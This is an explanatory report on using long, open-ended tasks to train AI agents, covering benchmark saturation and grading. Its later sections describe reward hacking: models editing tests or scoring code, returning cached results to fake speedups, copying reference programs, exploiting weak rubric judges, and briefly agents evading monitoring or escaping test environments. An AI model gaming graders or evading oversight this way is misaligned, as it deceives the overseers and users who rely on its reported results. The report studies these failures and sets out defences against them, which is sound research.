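The 16 attempts can run at the same time, but an update that depends on their grades still has to wait 12 hours. At that pace, 100 updates would take 50 days, and the 10,400 updates in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would take 14 years. With 32 tasks per update, as in that run, even 100 updates would take more than 600,000 hours of agent work.

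Training can continue while long attempts are still running, but the attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. Chambon and colleagues discarded attempts that were more than 30 updates old. Their smaller model went through about 10,000 updates in a day, so a 12-hour attempt would have been about 5,000 updates old when it finished. Long tasks would need much less frequent updates or a method that can learn from older attempts.

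*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning only to the smaller of two models, partly because of the cost. Thirty updates raised that model's score on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics modestly, from 21.7% to 24.9%. One reason may be that the attempts were long and their rewards rarely differed. When the model first learned from solutions written by stronger models, it reached 43.0% to 48.7% after the same number of updates. Copying good examples is a cheaper way to start, but it can't take a model past the best examples available.

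It is also hard to tell from a single grade which decisions in a 12-hour attempt were good. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a successful attempt reinforces its dead ends along with its best ideas. For web applications, Jin and colleagues had a language model trace each fault to the code that probably caused it. If an application scored below its group's average, the suspect code counted three times as much in the update as unrelated code. If the application scored above average, the suspect code got no extra reinforcement, while the rest of the code counted slightly more.

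Ding and Do trained the model on single steps instead of complete attempts. They saved about 2,800 intermediate points from the untrained model's attempts, had the model propose eight next steps from each point it trained on, and graded each step with the simulator. The whole run took about three and a half hours on one chip.

A developer could do something similar with a 12-hour task by saving the work after 11 hours and generating 16 versions of the last hour. That group would take 16 hours of work instead of 192. But this method would favour changes that raise the score within that hour. A model that spent the hour reorganizing its program, so that it could make much larger improvements later, would get a low grade.

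## How long existing open-ended tasks have stayed informative

A task that takes 12 hours per attempt is worth using only if it keeps separating good attempts from bad ones for a long time. The oldest open-ended tasks for AI agents date from about 2024, so their record is short. That record comes from benchmarks and a hiring test, which compare models or people, but training depends on differences between attempts by the same model.

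### RE-Bench

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research-engineering tasks, each with a continuous score. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. This is roughly what a deep task should produce, because most experts made progress but ran out of time before reaching the reference. According to a summary in CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, the leading models of late 2024 stopped improving after about two hours, while the experts kept improving.

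METR later used the same tasks to estimate time horizons, which require a pass or a fail for each attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass rates from METR's logs:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Cotra points out that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, the pass/fail version of RE-Bench went from useful to nearly useless. At an average pass rate of 97%, in at least 66% of groups of 16 attempts, the attempts would either all pass or all fail.

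The tasks may still be informative, because their original continuous scores might separate Opus 4.6's attempts. But METR can't simply switch back to those scores to calculate time horizons, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that measuring the time horizons of stronger models will require even longer tasks.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic keeps a continuous score on a test it uses to hire engineers. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how the test began in early 2024 and how Claude models made one version after another uninformative. More than 1,000 candidates have taken the test.

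Candidates receive a slow but correct program for a simulated AI chip and must make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. The program moves many items down a tree at once. The chip can carry out several operations per cycle and apply one operation to a whole row of numbers, but the starting program uses neither ability. Hume wanted a problem that didn't depend on a single insight and that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. This seems to have worked, because the best of the candidates who ignored the four-hour limit wrote small compilers to reduce the cycle count further.

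By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume could fix this fairly easily, because nobody had come close to exhausting the problem in four hours. He started the second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, added some new features to the chip and cut the time limit to two hours.

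The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human result within two hours. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

At that point, the test no longer worked for hiring. Anthropic lets candidates use AI on it, so anyone could get a top score by leaving the work to Claude. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude did alone. Hume was reluctant because people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem. Claude would be far ahead by then, and candidates' best strategy might be to watch it work.

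But the cycle count still separated models. Anthropic published the problem in January 2026 with its own results, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists several later runs. The table below also gives each run a log-ratio score, where 0 is the starting program of the two-hour version (18,532 cycles, according to documentation on Mintlify) and 1 is the best two-hour human result (about 1,790 cycles).

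| Run | Cycles | Beats or matches the human result | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | no | 0.92 |
| GLM 5.2, 3 hours | 1,990 | no | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 | yes | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours | 1,579 | yes | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | yes | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | yes | 1.08 |
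| GLM 5.2, 48 hours | 1,404 | yes | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 3 hours | 1,378 | yes | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with improved software | 1,363 | yes | 1.12 |
| Claude Fable 5, 4 hours | 999 | yes | 1.25 |

If the pass mark were the human result, eight of these ten runs would get the same grade, even though Fable 5's program takes 27% fewer cycles than the next best and 44% fewer than the human program.

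The table is weaker evidence about which model is better, because the time limits differ. Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.5's two-hour result by working much longer, and GLM 5.2 took 48 hours to come close to Opus 4.8's three-hour result. Paradigm also warns that its reference figures come from single runs and that repeats may give different results. But the measurement of each result is unusually reliable. A simulator counts the cycles, so there is no timing noise, and Paradigm scores each leaderboard entry by its worst result on nine random inputs.

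No two rows show the same model under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the table how much repeated attempts would differ. It does show that Opus 4.5 could still improve a lot after passing the human mark, from 1,790 to 1,363 cycles, when it had more time and better supporting software.

Hume says that when Anthropic published the problem, the fastest program people had written with unlimited time was still substantially better than Claude's best. Hume doesn't give the human program's cycle count, so it's unclear whether Fable 5 has since overtaken it.

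### A limit that turned out not to be one

For a while, any solution to the hiring problem seemed to need at least 2,048 cycles. Tejo explains the number in *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*. The program processes 32 batches of eight items in each of 16 rounds, and every item needs a value from the tree in every round. That makes 32 × 8 × 16 = 4,096 values to fetch from memory. The chip can fetch two per cycle, so fetching alone should take 2,048 cycles, however the program arranges everything else.

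The arithmetic is right, but a program doesn't have to fetch every value separately. If several items are at the same point in the tree, for example, one fetch is enough for all of them. Tejo looked for ways to avoid fetches and, with Claude Code writing much of the program, got into the 1,500s.

Opus 4.5 ran into a similar obstacle in Hume's test. It stopped after concluding, as most people do, that memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume gave it an achievable cycle count, it reasoned for a while and found a way around the problem.

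A developer who accepted the argument for 2,048 cycles might have made that the maximum score. Every run in the table except Opus 4's would then have received full marks, and the problem would have looked saturated by the time of Opus 4.5.

### Why a harder problem didn't last

Hume based his first attempt at a replacement on one of the trickier optimizations from real work at Anthropic, rearranging a table of data on a chip without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 found a way to avoid rearranging the data, so Hume changed the problem to rule this out. Opus 4.5 then got stuck, but it solved the new version when it had more time to think, which made the problem unsuitable as a test for candidates before any of them had tried it.

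Hume's explanation is that engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with the same problem, so Claude's training data included plenty of relevant material. The problem was very hard for a person working it out from scratch, but for Claude it was closer to applying a known technique in an unusual setting.

Anthropic's replacement test consists of puzzles to be solved in as few instructions as possible, using a tiny, unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed Hume's first puzzle, and colleagues confirmed that people could outperform it on the others. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well. Hume regrets that the puzzles are less realistic than the old problem, but the scores may depend less on luck because the new test has more independent parts.

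### EdgeBench and the shape of progress

*EdgeBench* is a broader test, with 134 tasks. The largest groups are science and machine learning, with 39 tasks, and software engineering, with 36. The rest cover optimization problems, office work, computer-checked proofs and games. ByteDance's researchers chose the tasks partly because their performance ceilings are too high for any current agent to reach. Experts averaged 57 hours per task, with some tasks taking up to 320 hours.

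The researchers gave five models three 12-hour runs on each task. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the best result found so far:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

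The models ranked in the same order at every time limit, and the gap between the best and worst grew from 15.7 points to 20.3, so the extra hours made them easier to tell apart. Scores also stayed well below the maximum, especially in optimization, where Opus 4.8 averaged only 36.5 after 12 hours.

The average scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

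Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time to reach half of that ceiling, and β controls how steep the curve is. The formula fits each model's average with an R² of at least 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining 5.5 hours to within about a point.

The formula implies that each doubling of time multiplies x / (1 − x) by 2^β, where x is the share of its ceiling that a model has reached. If β is 1, a doubling takes a model from 50% of its ceiling to 67%, but takes a model at 90% only to 95%.

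### Where the curve might come from

*EdgeBench* explains the curve with a model in which each task is a network of small parts, each worth some points. Solving one part makes related parts easier. Progress is slow early in a run, when the agent has few solved parts to build on, and late, when few parts remain. If any solved part is about equally likely to help with any unsolved one, the speed of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of points earned, so progress is fastest when the agent has half of the points.

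The other assumption is that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required. An agent then needs equal multiples of time, rather than equal amounts, to make equal steps. Together these give

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

and the formula for S(t) is the solution of this equation.

The data are good evidence that progress slows down. They also fit this account of why, but are much weaker evidence for it. The researchers tried three other S-shaped curves, which had typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points, barely worse than the 0.390 of their own formula. A straight line in log time, which has no ceiling, did clearly worse, with an error of 0.717 points, although it also had one parameter fewer.

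### What the fitted ceiling means for headroom

The scores in the table allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. For Opus 4.8, the only curve of this form that passes through the scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours has a ceiling of about 54 and reaches half of it in about 50 minutes. It predicts a score of 51.3 at 12 hours, exactly the score the researchers measured. On this curve, another 12 hours would raise the score by only about 1.5 points.

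After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 had already reached about 95% of the maximum predicted by the curve. This is some evidence against the hope that an agent will keep improving on a deep task for as long as it runs.

But the ceiling depends on both the model and the tasks. The researchers describe it as the score attainable within the range they fitted, not necessarily an absolute limit. A stronger model can follow a higher curve on the same tasks. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores imply a ceiling of about 35, which Opus 4.8 passed within two hours.

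Ceilings are also hard to estimate while a model is still improving steadily. The same calculation gives GLM-5.1 a ceiling of about 66, well above that of Opus 4.8, although GLM-5.1 scored 14 points lower at 12 hours. Because the published scores are rounded, the estimate for GLM-5.1 could be anywhere from 57 to 87 from rounding alone. It is therefore not good evidence that GLM-5.1 would overtake Opus 4.8 if both ran for long enough.

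The danger for training is that a model's attempts all level off at about the same score, with half the scale unused. Averages can't show whether this happens, because the smooth curve appears only when the researchers combine many tasks. On single tasks, scores stay flat for hours, jump suddenly or fall.

Progress within a run can be uneven. A GPT-5.5 agent had to use the original measurements to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. In 12 hours, it submitted 224 versions and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 versions noticeably improved its best score. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after feedback on each part of the analysis showed that the part on the motion of the two black holes was holding down the total score. Two attempts that end at different scores on such a task may differ in how well the agent used feedback, a skill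 worth reinforcing in training.

They may also differ in luck, since an agent that tries 224 versions will sometimes find a good one by chance. The researchers tested this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in the continuous runs and 36.1 in the best of the shorter ones. Repeated tries therefore explain much of a high score, but building on earlier work added almost seven points.

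The tasks may not leave room for improvement for long, because newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, the improvement over the first two hours grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that it doubles about every three months. Scores can't exceed 100, so the improvement can't double many more times. *EdgeBench* dates from July 2026 and its results cover roughly one generation of models, so it is too early to say how well the search for tasks with unreachable maximum scores succeeded.

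### PostTrainBench

In each run of PostTrainBench, the agent trains another language model to try to raise its score on one benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets a small model that has only been pre-trained, one H100 chip and ten hours, and it chooses its own data and methods. The leaderboard page, also titled *PostTrainBench*, lists four such models and seven benchmarks, including ones on school mathematics, programming and health.

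The companies that made the four models have also released finished versions, whose average score of 51.1% is a natural reference. Epoch AI argues that agents reaching that score would not necessarily saturate the benchmark, because the small models might be capable of more. But the companies usually used much more computing than one chip can provide in ten hours, so the best possible result within the limits could be above or below 51.1%.

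Agents were still well short of the reference in May 2026. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* uses a different average, on which the finished versions score 44.8%:

| Agent | Average |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 with a research method called ANDES | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, long-context version | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% |
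| GPT-5.2 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% |

The continuous score separates these agents, but some of the differences come from the setup. The long-context version of Opus 4.6 beat the ordinary one by 5.3 points, which is more than the gap between the ordinary version and GPT-5.4. ANDES made an even bigger difference, since GLM-4.7 scored only about 20% without it. That is a good sign for the task, because a better way of working can still earn a much higher score.

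The benchmark also has an unusually clear upper limit. Several of its seven tests are sets of questions marked right or wrong, such as grade-school problems and competition mathematics, so no agent can score above 100% on them. The task still leaves a lot of room for improvement because the models are small. To reach the limit, an agent would have to train a model with at most four billion parameters to answer every question correctly, and it would need better data and training methods long before that.

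### FrontierSWE

FrontierSWE, made by the company Proximal, went from too hard to partly too easy. When it came out, agents averaged 11 hours per task and solved almost none of the tasks, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

Prime Intellect helped design one of the tasks, in which agents speed up part of a language model from IBM. The grader measures speed only if the new code produces nearly the same numbers as the original on hidden inputs. Human engineers had already optimized the model, so the easy improvements were gone. Only two runs came close to a hidden, optimized version. In most of the others, the agent understood the task but couldn't make the code both fast and accurate enough.

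Even the two best runs only combined and adjusted existing fast routines. No agent submitted custom code at the lowest level the chip allows, which Prime Intellect considers one of the clearest places for further gains. The task was therefore hard for the agents of the time and still left room for improvement beyond the human-made version.

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, however, it fully saturated some tasks in the set, according to a Proximal post that Backlist reproduces. Proximal called the model the biggest jump in capability since the benchmark's release and said it often worked productively for close to 20 hours.

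Proximal released a second version of FrontierSWE in September. *EdgeBench* lists 17 tasks for the original, while Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34, including rewriting the version-control program git in another language, decoding speech from brain recordings and training a model to forecast the weather. Agents get up to 20 hours per task. Each run is scored from 0 to 100%, and a model's overall score is the average of five runs per task, averaged over all tasks. Unlike a score based on comparisons between models, this average doesn't change when a new model joins the leaderboard. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five runs, which helps readers see whether one model's attempts at the same task get different scores.

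Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the following averages from Proximal's tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.32 |

On the new version, Fable 5 again scored in the middle of the scale. Anthropic calls the benchmark far from saturated, and the average scores support this. But 38% of Fable 5.1's runs scored above 0.8, and for its overall average to be 0.57, the rest must have averaged between 0.31 and 0.43. Some tasks may therefore already be close to the top of their scale, while others have a lot of room left.

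Outright failures seem to be less of a problem than they were at the first launch. They made up 5% of Fable 5.1's runs, 6% of Opus 5's and 8% of Fable 5's. Nearly every run by these models now earns a score that training could compare with the scores of other runs.

### Why some tasks lasted longer

The hiring problem has the best record. Its cycle count has distinguished better results from worse ones from the first human attempts in early 2024 to Fable 5 in 2026, even though two versions of the test built on it failed as tests of people. Anthropic could compare models as long as the count could keep falling, but to compare candidates it also needed people to be able to beat the AI tools available to them within two hours.

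The expert time a task required was a poor guide to how long it stayed informative, because long and difficult work can still have a definite end. Some of FrontierSWE's tasks kept agents busy for most of a day but stopped being informative within one version of the benchmark. Hume's data-rearranging problem was harder than the original but didn't last past its first serious test.

Whether a task stays informative depends largely on what the grader rewards. A rewritten copy of git is finished once it behaves exactly like the original, unless the grader also measures something like speed. A weather forecast can keep getting more accurate long after it has become useful. FrontierSWE contains both kinds of task, and if some reach their top scores before others, its average will become harder to interpret as more of them do.

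A developer can also shorten a task's life by recording only passes and fails, as METR's time-horizon logs did for RE-Bench.

Deep tasks are also easier to renew. When Opus 4 beat the hiring test, Hume could keep most of the problem and give candidates a better starting program.

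## Reward hacking, weak judges and the case for a pass mark

Anthropic's cycle count is hard to fake because a simulator produces it, but many graders are easier to fool. Reward hacking means earning a high grade by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the timer or copying the stored answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key quality of a training task. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking.

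### Why a pass mark reduces the incentive to cheat

The main argument for pass marks is that they limit what a model can gain by cheating. Suppose a model can already write a correct program for the purchases task that runs in 0.5 seconds, and one of its attempts makes the grader record a false time of 0.001 seconds. With a pass mark of one second, both attempts get a 1, so training doesn't favor the false result. With an open-ended score, the false result gets a higher grade than the correct program, and an even lower false time would raise the grade further.

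GRPO's advantages show how much this matters. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight exploits the grader. With an open-ended score, the false result may be so far above the rest that it gets an advantage of about +2.5, while each honest attempt gets about −0.35, however good it is. The update then reinforces the exploit and ignores the differences between the honest attempts. With a pass mark, the exploit's advantage depends on how many honest attempts pass:

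| Honest attempts that pass | Exploit's advantage, pass mark | Exploit's advantage, open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 6 of 7 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| 3 of 7 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| 0 of 7 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The argument is strong for a model that nearly always passes honestly, but it fails for a model that can't pass honestly, because cheating is then the only way to earn a reward. *Kevin* (2025) describes this problem in training models to write programs for graphics chips. A small model often copied the existing program it was supposed to replace. According to the paper, when the model could not write a correct program, the copies were probably the only attempts with a positive reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then amplified their effect on training. Starting from a more capable model helped, but that model still cheated sometimes.

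*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what models do when they can't pass honestly. It changed the tests for existing programming tasks so that at least one test contradicted the instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions, so any pass was a cheat. On real software problems, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version and 54% in another. On short programming problems with a single altered test, it passed only 2.9%. These are 2025 models, and they could read and edit the tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models would cheat against a better grader, but they show that a pass mark alone doesn't prevent cheating.

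Zhong and colleagues also let models stop and report a task as flawed. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A developer who used it in training would have to make sure the model didn't learn to report every hard task as flawed.

The same thing happens outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, put models in the role of a salesperson who cannot reach a quota with valid sales, and some models reached it by recording invalid ones. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Across eight settings, the later model in each pair exploited its instructions 32% to 170% more often. All these models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable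 answers, which are usually graded pass/fail. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

On very hard tasks, agents cheat even when it rarely helps them pass. Leading agents solve fewer than 30% of the 20 long software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026). The paper's audit of 1,300 attempts found reward-hacking behaviour in 13.8% of them, including unsuccessful tries.

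The best-known comparison between open-ended and pass/fail tasks is in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a set of tasks where many grades are pass/fail and none can exceed 1. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, the open-ended set, which works out to about 30% of attempts. This fits the incentive argument, but the two sets differ in other ways. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to exploit and may have prompted o3 to try. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the agents used different supporting software. METR also searched for cheating differently in the two sets. A direct test of the argument would train the same model on the same tasks with both kinds of grade, and none of these studies did that.

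### Limiting the reward without a pass mark

A developer can also let the score rise with performance up to a cap. *AMDKernelVault* gives a program 0.4 points if it compiles, 1 more if its output is correct, and up to 1.5 more for speed. A correct program that is twice as fast as the reference gets about 1.8 points. A false thousandfold speedup gets 2.9, the same as a real fourfold one. The exploit still scores higher than most honest work, but a larger false speedup would earn no extra points.

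As with timing errors, a cap does little if training divides by the spread of the rewards, because the exploit still gets an advantage of about +2.5 when the honest attempts all score the same. *CUDA-L1* (2025) limits rewards after normalizing them, so no single high score, honest or not, can dominate an update. Ranking, as in RiVER, has a similar effect. The exploit ranks first, but the honest attempts behind it still get different rewards.

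For training on a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The paper's analysis suggests that very high predicted scores can stop reflecting the quality of the answer. But a reward that levels off also separates the best attempts less clearly, so a developer who wants to avoid this saturation has to accept some risk of rewarding high scores that don't reflect quality.

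### False speedups and other documented cases

Programs for graphics chips have produced some of the most striking false results, though they seem ideal for open-ended scores because a faster program with the same output is plainly better. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for an AI system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark for such programs. Leaving out tasks with known flaws reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some programs had appeared 50 to 120 times as fast by exploiting the benchmark.

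In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because the program returned saved results instead of calculating them again. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that this was also the most common exploit on GSO and SWE-fficiency, the two benchmarks for speeding up real software. SWE-fficiency's own detector missed it, so some of the runs that seemed to beat the human expert on that benchmark may not have done so.

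METR found that o3 changed scoring code and looked for existing answers on research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every attempt. o3 could recognize that this kind of behaviour went against what the user wanted. When METR showed it one of its plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tested them.

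Rules can help prevent the specific exploits they mention. *PostTrainBench* forbids agents from training a model on the test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed this rule and three others, and agents then cheated in four of five runs, though this is a very small sample. Rules are not always enough. Agents in *PostTrainBench* generally showed that they understood the ban, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly cheated on one of the tests, in runs with three of the four small models.

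Barber and Denain report that models have become better at not cheating over the past year, although cheating remains a top concern. Stronger models can also do more damage when they cheat. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention recent cases in which agents tried to evade monitoring, or broke out of their test environment and attacked outside systems.

### Making the grader harder to exploit

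The main defence is a strict validity check before scoring quality. In the FrontierSWE task of speeding up a language model, Prime Intellect says the check compared the model's internal values as well as its final output, which makes it harder to skip part of the calculation.

But the validity check is also a pass/fail grader, and a model can exploit it too. According to *Dr. Kernel* (2026), one earlier project rewarded programs only if they included a line that marks code for the graphics chip. Some programs included the line and the code but never ran that code. *Dr. Kernel* therefore uses a tool that records what runs. Lange and colleagues test each program with several kinds of input because KernelBench used only one.

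The model should also be unable to tamper with the grader. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes that the submitted program cannot change. *EdgeBench* runs its grader in a separate container, an isolated software environment. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) changes the inputs between tests, clears the chip's fast memory before each timing and checks that the timing functions have not been replaced.

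Making the tests read-only is a weaker defence than hiding them. Zhong and colleagues found that it stopped models from editing the tests, but a model could still read the test cases and write code that gave special answers to them. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because tests also help models that solve the task honestly. Giving the model practice cases and scoring it on a hidden set, as in the routing task, should avoid much of this drop.

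Hidden tests can't catch every hack either. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that agents often combine a general solution with a few tricks, and such programs can pass many of the hidden tests. It therefore also checks for edited test files, uses language models to judge the code and has a person review suspicious cases.

A defence that works early in training may fail once the model is more capable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) addresses this by repairing graders and then testing them against stronger agents. Developers should also be careful about adding more ways to earn points. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every extra part of a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

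### Results that look too good

An open-ended score gives a model more reason to cheat, but it can also make cheating easier to notice. The two exploits in the Terminal-Bench re-run by Dong and colleagues stood out only in the measured results. METR found many of the RE-Bench exploits by inspecting unusually high scores. It could not do this on HCAST, where an exploit and an honest success can both score 1. A developer who trains with a pass mark should therefore still record the measured quantity.

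A graphics chip's maximum speed limits how quickly a program can run, which gives graders a way to catch false timings. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of numbers, which takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion such operations per second, so if the grader records a time below 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong.

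*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes a system that combined physical limits, fixed rules and a judge model in live programming contests. When the judge model found a new exploit with high confidence, that exploit became the basis for an automatic rule that needed little compute. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the contests may have contributed, and the figures can't include exploits that nobody detected.

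Even a low rate of exploits matters in training. If exploits occurred independently at the contest rates, 43% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one at the 3.45% rate, and 6% would at the 0.37% rate. Each update that rewards an exploit makes it more likely next time, so the rate would not stay low on its own.

Checking high scores doesn't catch every exploit. METR used two methods to look for cheating in the same attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking high scores turned up three cases and a judge model found four, but only two cases were on both lists. Zhong and colleagues' judge models caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short programs but only 42 to 65% on larger software projects. A false speedup of 10% is especially hard to spot because it looks like ordinary good work.

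A real breakthrough can also look like cheating. On Anthropic's hiring problem, a grader that rejected any solution faster than the supposed limit of 2,048 cycles would have penalized the best ones. On a deep task, where the best results are better than anything seen before, someone may have to read the work to tell whether a surprising score is real.

METR warns that penalizing a model for using an exploit may teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses. It suggests fixing the grader instead, so that the exploit no longer works. The Stanford lab found that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect, so developers may have to keep fixing the grader for as long as the task is in use.

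### Who can judge work that no expert could finish?

The routing grader can compare two delivery plans even if both are better than any expert could produce. The same is true of running times, prediction errors and the cost of a building that meets the safety rules. For these tasks, the limits of human ability matter mainly when someone has to decide whether the validity check missed something.

Reports, plans and advice are different, because someone has to judge their quality directly. *EdgeBench* has 19 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and health care, and many are graded with rubrics. Dong and colleagues point out that such work has neither a strict validity check nor a natural quantity to measure. They would let language models help write graders but not give the grades, though they call this a design choice rather than a finding.

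An expert who couldn't write a better report can still find mistakes in it, for example by checking that the sources exist and the sums are right. Choosing the better of two reports without obvious mistakes is harder. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding the steps of a solution only if a grader can check each one independently. It also argues that a continuous score is safer the closer its measure is to the real goal. For example, the distance vans drive is very close to what a delivery company cares about, but the number of relevant facts in a medical answer is much further from what a patient needs.

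Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. They first had several language models grade answers to medical and science questions, with yes-or-no criteria for each question, and compared the results with the majority view of three stronger models:

| Judge model | Medical: agreement | Medical: credit given wrongly | Science: agreement | Science: credit given wrongly |
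|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 updates, they calculated the share of the model's newly earned credit on the criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. These shares are far higher than the error rates in the table because training favours answers that earn credit, including credit the judge gives by mistake. Some of the rise would happen anyway as the model ran out of real improvements to make.

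With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked after 200 updates and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. A stronger judge therefore helps a great deal, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

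The rubric caused a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strongest judges compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 2.91 points less concise and 1.02 points worse overall.

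The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. It is much easier to list facts and warnings that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is only correlational. They also trained each version only once and relied on language models for the final comparison. On single criteria, though, those models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

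These results are also a warning about relying on a bounded score. The reward was capped at 1, and each criterion was a small pass mark. But the model was still far from full marks when training ended, so it could always gain by meeting another criterion, honestly or not.

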